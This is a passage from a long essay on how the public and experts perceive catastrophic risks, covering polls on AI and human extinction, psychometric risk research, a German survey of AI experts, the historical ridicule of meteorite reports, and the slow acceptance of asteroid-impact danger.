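Naming a cause can even make people express a fear that they have just denied. Early in its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, whatever the cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine specific causes, and concern was 46% for AI, 53% for a pandemic and 66% for nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity is also concerned that humanity will end. The three-point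 difference for AI could be chance, but the 23-point difference for nuclear weapons is too large for that. Only 17% of people were unconcerned about all nine causes, so about 83% were concerned about at least one, almost twice the 43% who had expressed concern when no cause was named.

YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. The four stages of answering suggest how it happens. The phrase "nuclear weapons" brings many more memories to mind than "the end of the human race" does. Some people may also have answered an easier question, about how much nuclear weapons worry them in general.

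Bored respondents can also give every item in a long list of threats the same rating. One in ten people in the YouGov poll expressed concern about all nine causes, which included an alien invasion. Krosnick reports that giving identical ratings is more common among less educated people. A long list could therefore make them seem more or less afraid of AI than graduates, depending on which rating they chose.

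The figures above 43% can also reflect real fear, because a person can have a fear and not think of it when the question is vague. The unprompted 43% is better for judging what people already have on their minds, and the higher, prompted figures are better for judging how they will react when somebody warns them.

### Belief without priority

In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity. Rethink Priorities found little everyday worry about AI that same month, and a similar result in June. Only 4% of its April respondents picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% who picked nuclear war. People with at most a high school education were slightly more likely than others to say they didn't worry about AI at all.

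Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents can take "concerned" to mean how probable they think an event is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. People can think an event likely without being concerned about it. In YouGov's poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some of those who thought it likely but weren't concerned presumably trust in what comes afterward.

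In The Argument's poll from the start of June 2026, roughly 7% of those who expected AI to cause human extinction made it a top issue, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. These percentages are imprecise because they are inferred from rounded figures, but expecting extinction seems to have had very little effect on whether people treated AI as a political priority. Most of the voters who ranked it highly must have had other reasons, such as concern about jobs.

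Two weeks later, a poll for Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in their own words. AI was not among the twelve categories of answers, the smallest of which was climate, at 1%. Some answers about AI may have been counted under "economy" or in the 6% marked "other".

People who say they expect extinction but care more about petrol prices may still believe what they say. A question about the most important issue measures urgency and what people expect politicians to deal with now, as well as belief, so a low ranking doesn't show disbelief. In an experiment published in 2011, Yeager, Larson and Krosnick found that Americans rarely named global warming or the environment when asked for the most important problem. Other respondents, asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody did anything to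 stop it, named global warming or the environment more often than anything else. A large majority also wanted the federal government to put substantial effort into preventing such future problems.

Extinction is also hard to worry about from day to day. In Rethink Priorities' data, worry about AI was more closely linked to expecting it to do more harm than good than to expecting it to cause extinction. The organisation suggests that people find losing a job easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and that they may dwell on job loss more because they can prepare for it.

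Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks that voters will treat AI's dangers as theoretical until they feel the effects themselves, and that opinion could then change quickly. Jain compares this with abortion, where polls had shown that ending the constitutional right would be unpopular but gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened in 2022. The Argument's poll offers some evidence for this view. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. However, those effects are on jobs, and it is less clear what, short of a serious accident, would make the danger of extinction feel real.

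Low salience is a reason to doubt that these beliefs are firm, because people who seldom think about a subject are more likely to form a new answer each time they are asked, from whatever they happen to remember. *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham 2023) found that even people who claimed to be 100% certain of falsehoods about subjects such as climate change and vaccine side effects often gave different answers when asked again later. Beliefs about AI and extinction are probably no more stable, because the subject is less familiar. Interviewing the same people twice, some months apart, would test conviction better than asking them to rank AI against the cost of living.

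## How experts and lay people judge what counts as risky

People can misunderstand each other when they discuss a danger because they mean different things by "risky". One person may be thinking of how many people a hazard kills in an ordinary year, and another of how bad the worst case could be. In the late 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein helped to develop the psychometric approach, which researchers can use to distinguish these meanings. They measure perceived risk, or how risky a person judges something to be, and then look for the features of a hazard that predict it.

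### Thirty hazards

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), in *Rating the Risks*, asked four groups of Americans to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Three groups were lay people: students, members of the League of Women Voters, and members of the Active Club, a service club for business and professional people. The fourth group assessed risks for a living. Participants ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky.

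Students and League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while the Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts also thought police work and mountain climbing were much less risky than the lay groups did, but they thought surgery, swimming, electric power and X-rays were riskier.

The gap over nuclear power reflected expertise rather than education. Students, civic volunteers and professionals are educated, yet two of these three groups disagreed with the experts as sharply as possible. The lay groups also disagreed among themselves. Active Club members considered pesticides and spray cans much safer than the other two groups did, probably because of their outlook more than any special knowledge of chemicals.

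### Dread and unfamiliarity

To find out what lay people meant by "risky", the researchers had all four groups rate each hazard on nine scales. The scales included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new, whether it kills many people at once, and whether people dread it.

Ratings on the nine scales overlapped a great deal. Hazards that people judged voluntary, for example, they usually also judged well known and controllable. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could produce such overlaps. Software finds two scores for each hazard and two weights for each scale that together reproduce the average ratings as closely as possible:

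*rating of hazard h on scale s ≈ a(s) × dread(h) + b(s) × unfamiliarity(h)*

Researchers name the two factors by looking at which scales have large weights. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as catastrophic, likely to kill those it reaches, and frightening to think about. Later versions with more scales added lack of control and danger to future generations to dread. A hazard scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, if neither scientists nor the people exposed understand it well, and if its harm takes time to appear. Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, but people judged them more familiar, more voluntary and less catastrophic.

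An engineered pandemic would score high on both factors. It could kill millions of people who never agreed to the risk, and nobody could be sure of stopping it. Nobody has seen one, people could carry the infection before they knew it, and scientists cannot say how likely such a pandemic is. Loss of control over AI should score at least as high, because lack of control is part of its definition and experts disagree about how it would happen and how likely it is. Researchers have also used the method to survey people about asteroid impacts.

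Experts and lay people gave similar average ratings on the nine scales, and the same two factors appeared in every group. The experts therefore agreed with lay people that nuclear power was unfamiliar, dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but how risky they judged it to be was unrelated to any of these qualities. For students and League members, the researchers could predict risk judgements almost perfectly from ratings of dread and lethality and from people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years.

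### Average deaths and worst cases

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards. The experts' risk ratings matched these estimates so closely that the researchers thought experts treated "risk" and "annual deaths" as the same thing. Lay people's ratings matched them only moderately well. The study is usually read as showing that experts judge risk by expected deaths, while lay people also consider catastrophe, control and the fate of future generations.

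Expected deaths are the number of deaths in each possible accident multiplied by its probability, added up over all the accidents:

*expected deaths = p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + …*

A machine with a 1% chance of killing five people and a 2% chance of killing one has an expected toll of 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* quotes a 1985 example that applies this calculation to a rare disaster. The worst reactor meltdown that analysts normally considered would kill 50,000 people but had a probability of one in 100 million per reactor per year. That averages one death per reactor every 2,000 years, or about 2% of the average harm from reactor accidents, so the accident that frightens people most adds very little to the calculated risk.

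Lay people imagined a nuclear disaster far deadlier and far more likely than the US government had estimated. In the 1979 study, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in the following year. *Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of the gap between nuclear power's few deaths and its very high perceived risk to this fear of disaster.

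The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg gives a similar account of lay judgement in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002). He reports that people who define risk by its consequences rate risks higher than people who define it by probability. Severity matters most to their judgements, as long as the probability is above some very low threshold.

Even a very unlikely catastrophe can look large when measured by expected deaths. An event that would kill all eight billion people alive causes 80 expected deaths a year if its annual probability is one in 100 million, and 800,000 if it is one in 10,000. This may partly explain why Jonathan Wiener finds experts more worried than the public about rare global disasters. For a novel catastrophe, though, the whole estimate depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

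Even where engineers had calculated such probabilities, critics doubted that the figures meant much. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites the nuclear critic John Holdren, who argued that a safety analysis of something as complex as a reactor is too likely to contain a serious error for its tiny probabilities to be believable. As an invented example, suppose an analysis puts the yearly chance of an accident at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis missed something important, and the true yearly chance in that case is one in 10,000, then the possible mistake alone contributes a chance of one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure.

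Experts can also overlook causes of failure that are left out of an analysis. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, students saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start and estimated how often each was to blame. Other students saw the diagram with half of the named causes removed. To account for the missing causes, they should have assigned about 47% of failures to "all other problems", but they assigned 14%. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did better, but they still overlooked half of what the diagram left out, assigning about 22% instead of 44%. An engineer listing the ways a new technology could fail has less experience with it than a mechanic has with cars.

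Lay people rely on how easily a danger comes to mind, so merely discussing a remote one can make it seem probable. Slovic and colleagues describe scientists who warned in the 1970s about hypothetical risks from moving genes between organisms, and soon regretted it as the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. Similarly, an engineer who explains why each possible leak from a nuclear waste store is improbable may only leave the audience surprised at how many kinds of leak there are. Warnings about AI can have the same effect, because explaining how control could be lost means describing it happening.

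### Whether the gap is real

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. Later ones often compared groups that differed in social background as well as expertise, and background also affects risk judgements (white men, for instance, tend to give low ratings). A survey comparing mostly male engineers with a mixed public could therefore find a gap that was not caused by expertise. The nine studies are too flawed to show that experts and lay people judge risk alike, but they are also a poor basis for claiming that experts judge risk by the facts while the public responds only to fear.

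The experts in the 1979 sample were a very small group of professional risk assessors, and Sjöberg finds it implausible that they had expert knowledge of 30 very different hazards. If they knew little about surgery or mountain climbing beyond the published death rates, it is not surprising that their ratings followed those rates.

Studies of people who specialise in a single hazard gave a different result. Nuclear engineers and scientists in Sweden rated the risks of nuclear power much lower than the public did, but they rated radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, about the same. Food specialists likewise gave lower ratings than the public only to the food risks they were responsible for. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg (2006) concludes more generally that experts perceive risk as the public does unless they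 have to manage it themselves, in which case they judge it drastically smaller.

Specialists may give low ratings because they know what safeguards exist, or because they are uncomfortable thinking of their own work as dangerous. The nuclear specialists presumably understood radon as well as they understood reactors, which is some evidence against the idea that knowledge alone lowers ratings. But radon may be more dangerous than reactors, in which case knowledge would explain both ratings.

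Sjöberg also doubts that dread and unfamiliarity explain as much as the original studies suggested. Those studies analysed group averages, which conceal disagreement between individuals. A model can predict the average rating of nuclear power very well but explain little about why one person fears it and another does not. The psychometric model accounts for about 20% of the variation in perceived risk among individuals, compared with 60% or more for averages. Dread may also be an effect of perceived risk, since people who conclude that a technology is dangerous will come to dread it. Newness has little effect on its own, and Sjöberg found that it mattered less than whether people felt a technology interfered with nature.

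If newness matters so little, being unprecedented may not be enough to make a disaster frightening. That would fit the polls in which Americans say AI could end humanity but seldom worry about it.

Distrust of experts is another popular explanation for public fear, but it typically accounts for only about 10% of the variation in perceived risk. After two small Swedish communities voted against further studies for a nuclear waste store, interviews showed that some residents who trusted the industry and the authorities still did not want the store. Sjöberg suspected that they doubted science itself. Later surveys found that perceived risk is more closely related to the belief that science does not have all the answers than to distrust of experts. A person who thinks that scientists cannot foresee the effects of a new technology such as AI may fear it more, or may dismiss their predictions of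 disaster.

Whether experts or lay people worry more depends on the hazard. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, summarise comparisons from several fields. A 2007 study of 46 experts and 375 lay people found that the experts saw less risk in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, and that the gap was due to differences in values as well as knowledge. Health specialists, however, worry more than the public about smoking and obesity, much as the risk assessors of 1979 worried more about surgery and X-rays. Experts and residents of high-risk areas often agree about hurricanes. Specialists tend to worry more than the public about hazards that kill many people without much drama, and less about new technologies that they work on themselves.

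### Experts and the German public on AI

Sjöberg's findings suggest that the people who build AI, as experts on a new technology, will see less risk in it than the public does. Brauner and colleagues tested this with a version of the psychometric approach. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each participant saw 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI would do or be within ten years. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

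| Average over all scenarios | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The experts expected more of these developments to happen and saw less risk and more benefit in them. Even so, they rated the scenarios slightly negatively overall.

Brauner and colleagues then used a regression for each group to find out how people combine risks and benefits into an overall verdict. On the scale from −100 to +100, the results were:

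*experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit*

*public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit*

If two members of the public see the same benefit in AI but one rates its risk ten points higher, the regression predicts that person's overall verdict will be 3.6 points lower. Between two experts, the predicted gap is only about two points. Both groups give benefit more weight than risk, about three times as much among experts and twice as much among the public. Judging by the standard errors, the two groups probably do weigh risk differently, but the size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 119 experts.

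Experts are more positive about AI than the public because they rate its risks and benefits differently. The different weights the two groups give those ratings do not explain the gap. Putting one group's average ratings into the other group's equation shows this. With the experts' equation, the public's ratings give an overall value of −20, the same as the public's actual value. With the public's equation, the experts' ratings give a value of about zero, slightly more positive than the experts' actual −4. Benefit contributes most to the gap, because the groups differ more on it than on risk and it also carries the larger weight. In American polls too, education was related more to hope about AI than to fear of it.

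The difference in weights also nearly disappears when comparing scenarios rather than people. Each extra point of risk lowers a scenario's value by 0.48 points for experts and 0.50 for the public, so experts dislike risky uses of AI about as much as the public does. But an expert who sees a lot of risk in AI in general can still think well of it. Among the public, people who saw more risk usually saw less benefit (a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among experts). Many lay people may have one general feeling about AI that affects all their answers, whereas experts keep its risks and benefits more separate.

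Individual scenarios show where the two groups part ways:

| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| flies and lands aeroplanes on its own | 45 | 25 | −13 | 37 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
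| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |

The public leaned towards expecting loss of control within ten years, and the experts leaned against it. But the experts saw more risk than the public did in criminal misuse, in AI that favours some groups over others, and in AI surveillance of public places. Sjöberg's rule fits part of this pattern, since experts worried little about whether a system they might build could land a plane and more about what criminals would do with AI. Favouring certain groups, however, is a fault in the systems themselves, so under the rule experts should have rated that risk low.

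The public's answers about extinction do not fit the theory of dread. Under that theory, a disaster that ends humanity should rank at or near the top for perceived risk, yet the public rated 27 other scenarios as riskier, among them AI deciding whom to hire. They may have rated it lower because they thought it unlikely, and some may not have seriously imagined it. On average, the public rated the destruction of humanity at −43 for overall value, less bad than misuse by criminals at −66, while the experts gave it −81. Brauner and colleagues write that the public was more negative than the experts about existential threats, but their averages show the reverse. Half of the lay participants finished the survey, with 75 ratings and several personality questions, in less than ten minutes, so their answers are better evidence of first impressions than of considered beliefs about extinction.

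Rowe and Wright's criticism about social background applies to this study too. Men made up 78% of the experts and 48% of the public, and the median age was about 37 for the experts and 51 for the public. The comparisons do not adjust for either difference, even though women were much more likely than men to be very concerned about AI in Quinnipiac's American poll. The study also uses the label "expert" loosely, since just over half of the 119 described themselves as well informed or as having basic knowledge, not as experts.

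AI experts are also not representative of educated people in general. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Quinnipiac's poll also found slightly greater concern among American graduates. Education may therefore make people a little more wary of AI, while people who work on the technology tend to see less risk in it.

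## Ridicule as a filter, from meteorites to asteroid defence

A warning about an unprecedented disaster resembles many other dramatic claims, most of which are false. Someone who dismisses such claims quickly will usually be right but will sometimes reject a true one without looking at the evidence. If education strengthens this habit, graduates could be slower than other people to accept a novel catastrophic risk, even one they know nothing about.

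### Education and extraordinary claims

Research on conspiracy theories suggests that education has some effect of this kind. In 2017 the psychologist Jan-Willem van Prooijen reported two Dutch surveys, the second of them nationally representative, in which better-educated people were less likely to believe conspiracy theories. They were also less inclined to think that complex problems have simple solutions, and they felt less powerless. Both differences helped to account for the gap in belief. Distrust of simple solutions went with analytic thinking, which schools try to teach. Feeling less powerless may come more from the jobs and security that a degree often brings.

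Belief that the world is about to end follows a similar pattern. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of US adults said humanity was living in the end times, and graduates were less likely to say so than people without a degree. Religion complicates the comparison, because most evangelical Protestants said yes and few atheists did. Respondents who believed in the end times were also less receptive to scientific warnings about climate change, which 51% of them considered an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62% of those who did not believe in the end times.

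Quick dismissal saves time, as when a physicist throws away plans for a perpetual-motion machine without finding the mistake. Predictions of doomsday also have a poor record. Boslough (2026), in *Preventing and Correcting Spread of Misinformation About Near-Earth Objects*, warns that press coverage of asteroids and comets often spreads falsehoods, particularly when the stories involve global catastrophe. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, describes a false alarm that viewers would have been right to laugh at. In December 1989, the New China News Agency mistranslated an American story and announced that an asteroid was about to hit China. The agency withdrew the report some hours later, but the evening television news had already repeated it.

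However, people who judge claims this way will treat a true claim like the false ones it resembles. If they also mock anyone who takes that claim seriously, the evidence that could correct them may never reach them.

### Stones from the sky

In the late eighteenth century, most educated Europeans denied that stones fall from the sky, although country people kept reporting that they had seen it happen. In *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies* (1978), the sociologist Ron Westrum studied the controversy to find out how scientists treat reports from outsiders.

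French scientists had good reasons to doubt that stones fell from the sky. *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research* (Marvin, 2007) explains that Aristotle and Newton had taught that there were no small bodies in space beyond the Moon. Popular tradition also included rains of blood, milk and flesh. Collectors had examined many "thunderstones" that had supposedly fallen from the clouds and correctly recognised them as fossils, lumps of pyrite and prehistoric axe heads.

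On 13 September 1768, harvesters at Lucé in France heard thunderclaps and a loud hiss, then saw a stone plunge into a field. They found it half-buried and too hot to pick up. A priest sent a piece to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris, where three chemists, including the young Antoine Lavoisier, found that it was 55.5% "vitrifiable earth", 36% iron and 8.5% sulphur. They concluded that it was sandstone rich in pyrite, a mineral made of iron and sulphur, and that it had never been in the sky. They thought lightning had struck it on the ground and melted its surface, although the sky had been clear and the witnesses had not reported any lightning.

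While the chemists were working, they received a second, very similar stone from Normandy. They took the resemblance to mean that lightning tends to strike rocks containing pyrite. A third stone, from Artois in the far north, was essentially identical. Three matching stones from distant places, each with its own report of a fall, were much better evidence of a common origin than any one alone. The Academy was more cautious than its chemists, and in a short published note it said it was far from concluding that thunder had produced the stones and invited physicists to send in anything new on the subject.

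Accepting that invitation took some courage. In *The Effect of Ridicule*, a section of the same study, Westrum recounts that the Italian scholar Domenico Tata could hardly keep from laughing when the Prince of Tarsia told him about a stone that had fallen in Calabria. Tata changed his mind after the prince sent him the stone and a statement from the witnesses. But friends warned him that savants, and the even worse "half-savants", would attack him or humour him without believing him. He kept the account to himself for 39 years and published it in 1794, after another fall near Siena.

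Large numbers of witnesses did not always persuade sceptics. On 24 July 1790 a brilliant fireball crossed southern France and stones fell on several villages around Barbotan. Jean Saint-Amans thought the stories absurd and demanded an official testimonial, expecting that nobody would supply one. He soon received a notarised statement, signed by a mayor and his deputy, that at least 300 citizens had seen the fall. Saint-Amans took this as new proof that country people would believe anything, and he persuaded a journal editor to publish a lament about a whole municipality certifying folk tales. Six years later Nicolas Baudin, a physics professor who had seen the fireball, described the event in *La Décade*. The journal's editors added a footnote saying that he would have been "more philosophical to doubt the fact in the first place".

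Some scholars saw disbelief as part of being educated. In 1790 Andreas Stütz, the assistant director of the imperial natural history collection in Vienna, published the sworn testimony of seven people about a mass of iron that had fallen in Croatia in 1751. He found the witnesses artless and consistent, and thought something real probably lay behind their accounts. But he also wrote that it would be "unpardonable" to believe such fairy tales in his own day, though even the most enlightened Germans might have believed in falling iron in 1751, when people knew so little natural history. He concluded that lightning had produced the iron.

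The German physicist Ernst Chladni read the same testimony and believed it. He had trained as a lawyer, and in 1793 he spent three weeks in the library at Göttingen collecting reports of fireballs and falling stones. Reports from different countries and centuries agreed so closely that he concluded the witnesses were telling the truth. His 1794 book listed 18 falls and argued that the stones came from space and produced fireballs as they fell. He had hesitated to publish because he expected a hostile reaction, which the book did receive. Westrum notes that Chladni would not name the physicists who agreed with him, for fear of harming their reputations.

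Opinion changed once other people could check the evidence. Four more well-publicised falls occurred between 1794 and 1798. The chemist Edward Howard and the mineralogist Jacques-Louis de Bournon then showed that stones from several places resembled one another but not the known rocks of the Earth's crust. Howard also found nickel in the stones' metal grains and in the lumps of iron that people had found far from any volcano. These results, published in February 1802, convinced some leading scientists in England, France and Germany.

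On 26 April 1803 nearly 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy, and the French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. Biot questioned people of different occupations in many villages and mapped where the stones had landed. He also checked that nobody in the area had known of such stones before that day. His report won over nearly all the remaining sceptics.

Westrum has no doubt that ridicule slowed science, but it was not the only obstacle. The chemists who examined the Lucé stone soon had three meteorites to study but still reached the wrong conclusion. Many scientists could not take the reports seriously until Biot and the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested that volcanoes on the Moon might be ejecting the stones. The theory was wrong, but it made falling stones seem physically possible.

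The meteorite case is also weak evidence of how often educated scepticism fails. Westrum points out that people who believe in UFOs and sea serpents like to cite meteorites because scientists were wrong about them. Reports that savants were right to ignore, such as rains of milk, are much less famous.

### The effect of missing reports

A little arithmetic shows how ridicule can mislead someone who reasons perfectly well. Suppose a savant thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that stones fall from the sky, which means odds of 1 to 999. Suppose also that a report like the one from Lucé is 20 times likelier to appear if stones do fall than if they don't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the savant should multiply the odds by 20 for each independent report:

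*odds after n reports = (1/999) × 20ⁿ*

| Reports received | Odds that stones fall | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 20 to 999 | 2% |
| 2 | 400 to 999 | 29% |
| 3 | 8,000 to 999 | 89% |

After one report, the savant should still be nearly certain that the witness made a mistake. After three, he should think that stones probably do fall. If fear of ridicule keeps two of the three witnesses quiet, he will stay at 2% even though his reasoning is sound, because he has heard only one report.

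The calculation assumes that the reports are independent and that each is strong evidence. The editors of *La Décade* disputed both assumptions. They argued that people stunned by a fireball assume pieces of it have landed nearby. Villagers then go looking, find a blackish stone and decide it has just fallen, and as the story spreads they find thousands more. If so, there would be nearly as many reports even if stones never fell. If each report were only three times as likely when stones do fall as when they don't, three reports would raise the probability to less than 3%. This was a sensible objection, and people could test it by comparing the black stones with the local rock, as Howard and de Bournon later did with stones from several falls.

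Savants could also read too much into a lack of reports. Suppose that if stones did fall, there would be a 90% chance of at least one report reaching Paris in any ten years. Ten years without a report would then cut the odds that stones fall to a tenth of their previous value. But if ridicule lowers the chance of a report to 30%, there is a 70% chance of hearing nothing even when stones are falling, and the odds should fall by only 30%. In *Meteorites and Other Anomalies*, Westrum describes scientists making this mistake. They were extremely sceptical of reports from outsiders, yet assumed that news of any real event would somehow reach them.

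A savant who learns that ridicule silences witnesses has a reason to go and question them, as Biot did at L'Aigle, or to search the old records, as Chladni did. He can't simply count one report as three, because mockery also silences witnesses who are mistaken, and he doesn't know how reliable the missing reports would have been.

### Silence in a smoke-filled room

Ridicule can discourage people from admitting that they are worried about human extinction, even though there are no eyewitnesses to keep quiet. If everyone hides their worry, each person will see others looking calm and may conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

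The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley showed something like this in an experiment published in 1968. They asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a wall vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported it. Of ten who sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and carried on writing, only one did. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants, and somebody reported the smoke in three of the groups. If each person had been as likely to act as the students who were alone, somebody should have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

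The students who stayed in the room often coughed and waved the smoke away. Afterwards they said they had taken it for steam or air-conditioning vapour. Two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley concluded that people in an unclear situation look to others for guidance while trying to appear calm themselves, and so mislead one another.

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this experiment to explain why so few people were speaking publicly about the dangers of AI. He pointed out that smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. People leave the building when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. Yudkowsky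 expected no such alarm for AI. He thought the signs would remain open to dispute until very late, and that people would keep waiting for someone else to react first.

If he is right, the calm of educated people is weak evidence that AI is safe. It isn't evidence of danger either, because people are also calm when there is no danger. The experiment also suggests that embarrassment is only part of the explanation. As far as anyone can tell from what the students said, the calm of the others had persuaded them that the smoke was harmless. They did not say that they had been frightened and too shy to speak. An educated person surrounded by unworried colleagues may likewise be sincerely unworried.

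The CAIS statement of 2023 was a partial test of Yudkowsky's argument, because it allowed people to express concern alongside famous scientists and chief executives. Public concern was widespread by 2026, but AI had also become far more capable and familiar, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from people feeling free to speak. The unprompted answers in Rethink Priorities' British survey did not suggest that graduates are especially afraid of looking silly.

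### The giggle factor

Two centuries after educated people laughed at the uneducated over meteorites, scientists were themselves ridiculed over asteroid impacts. A few astronomers had written about the danger since the 1940s, and in the late 1960s a class of engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how to stop an asteroid heading for Earth. Chapman, an astronomer who took part in much of what followed, writes that their study led nowhere.

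The subject became scientifically respectable in 1980. The physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and their colleagues had found a layer of clay in Italy that was unusually rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. The layer dated from when the dinosaurs died out. They proposed that an asteroid about six miles wide had hit the Earth and caused the extinction. Most scientists outside palaeontology came to agree during the 1980s, and around 1991 geologists recognised a huge buried crater in Mexico as the impact site.

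Scientists took longer to treat impacts as a danger to people now alive. A NASA-sponsored workshop considered the question in 1981, and some of its members estimated the chance of an impact destroying civilisation at about 1 in 100,000 a year. The workshop never published its report. Chapman found that the chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work to finish it. In 1988 Chapman and his colleague David Morrison submitted a summary of the subject, *Risk to civilization*, to a conference on mass extinctions, complaining that people had hardly discussed the danger. The organisers rejected it at first, partly because they feared that talk of a present-day threat would distort a rational debate about the past. After an appeal, they let the two men put up a poster but not give a talk.

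Chapman uses "giggle factor" for the laughter that greeted the subject once it reached politicians and the press. When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about impacts in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists and comedians mocked him, partly because he was already a favourite target. The episode is unlikely to have encouraged other politicians to raise the subject.

Congress nevertheless told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids, and Morrison chaired the committee that produced the Spaceguard report of 1992. The committee proposed six large telescopes around the world, which would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years, they would find 90% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit. Most of these would be harmless, and astronomers would probably have decades of warning about any that were not.

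A second workshop, on destroying or deflecting asteroids, damaged the cause. It took place at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and was closed to the press. Edward Teller, a co-inventor of the hydrogen bomb, wanted to practise by deflecting an asteroid with a nuclear explosion. Relying on a faulty analysis, some participants considered very small asteroids a serious threat, although these burn up in the atmosphere. Journalists suspected that weapons designers wanted new work after the Cold War and that astronomers wanted money for telescopes. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!"

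NASA printed few copies of the two reports and issued no press release. It had reportedly offered $1.5 million for research to improve the search, but by 1993 this had shrunk to less than $500,000. Chapman partly blames the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller's plans. He also says the official in charge thought asteroid searches would compete with the basic science he preferred to fund. Some of the rejected work was Chapman's own, which gave him an interest in the matter but makes him more credible when he gives reasons other than ridicule. Suspicion of people who stood to gain from the warning was also reasonable, even though the astronomers were right about the large asteroids.

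In July 1994 fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter and left black spots as big as the Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. Astronomers learned little about the danger from the collision, because they already had sound estimates of how often large objects strike the Earth. But it was front-page news around the world for a week, and Chapman thinks it made the public see impacts as a real possibility rather than a theoretical curiosity. The collision was much like the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thinks AI will lack, because everyone saw it and knew that others had too.

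Even so, the money came slowly. Congress asked for a new search plan before the last fragments had hit Jupiter, but NASA, citing its budget, advised against starting when it delivered the plan in 1995. Political interest revived in March 1998, when astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, a warning they withdrew a day later. Two films about impacts were due that summer. By then NASA had adopted the goal of finding 90% of dangerous asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years, and in July it set up an office for the work. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) recounts that a later US law required NASA to find 90% of dangerous asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, a deadline it missed. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

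The astronomers had advantages that people who warn about AI lack. They could point to craters and count asteroids, and a sceptic could check their figures. They were also asking for only a few telescopes, whereas a campaign to slow AI development threatens a large industry. Ridicule may have delayed asteroid defence by some years, but it could not last long because people could measure the hazard and the precaution cost so little.

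### What the public thinks about asteroids

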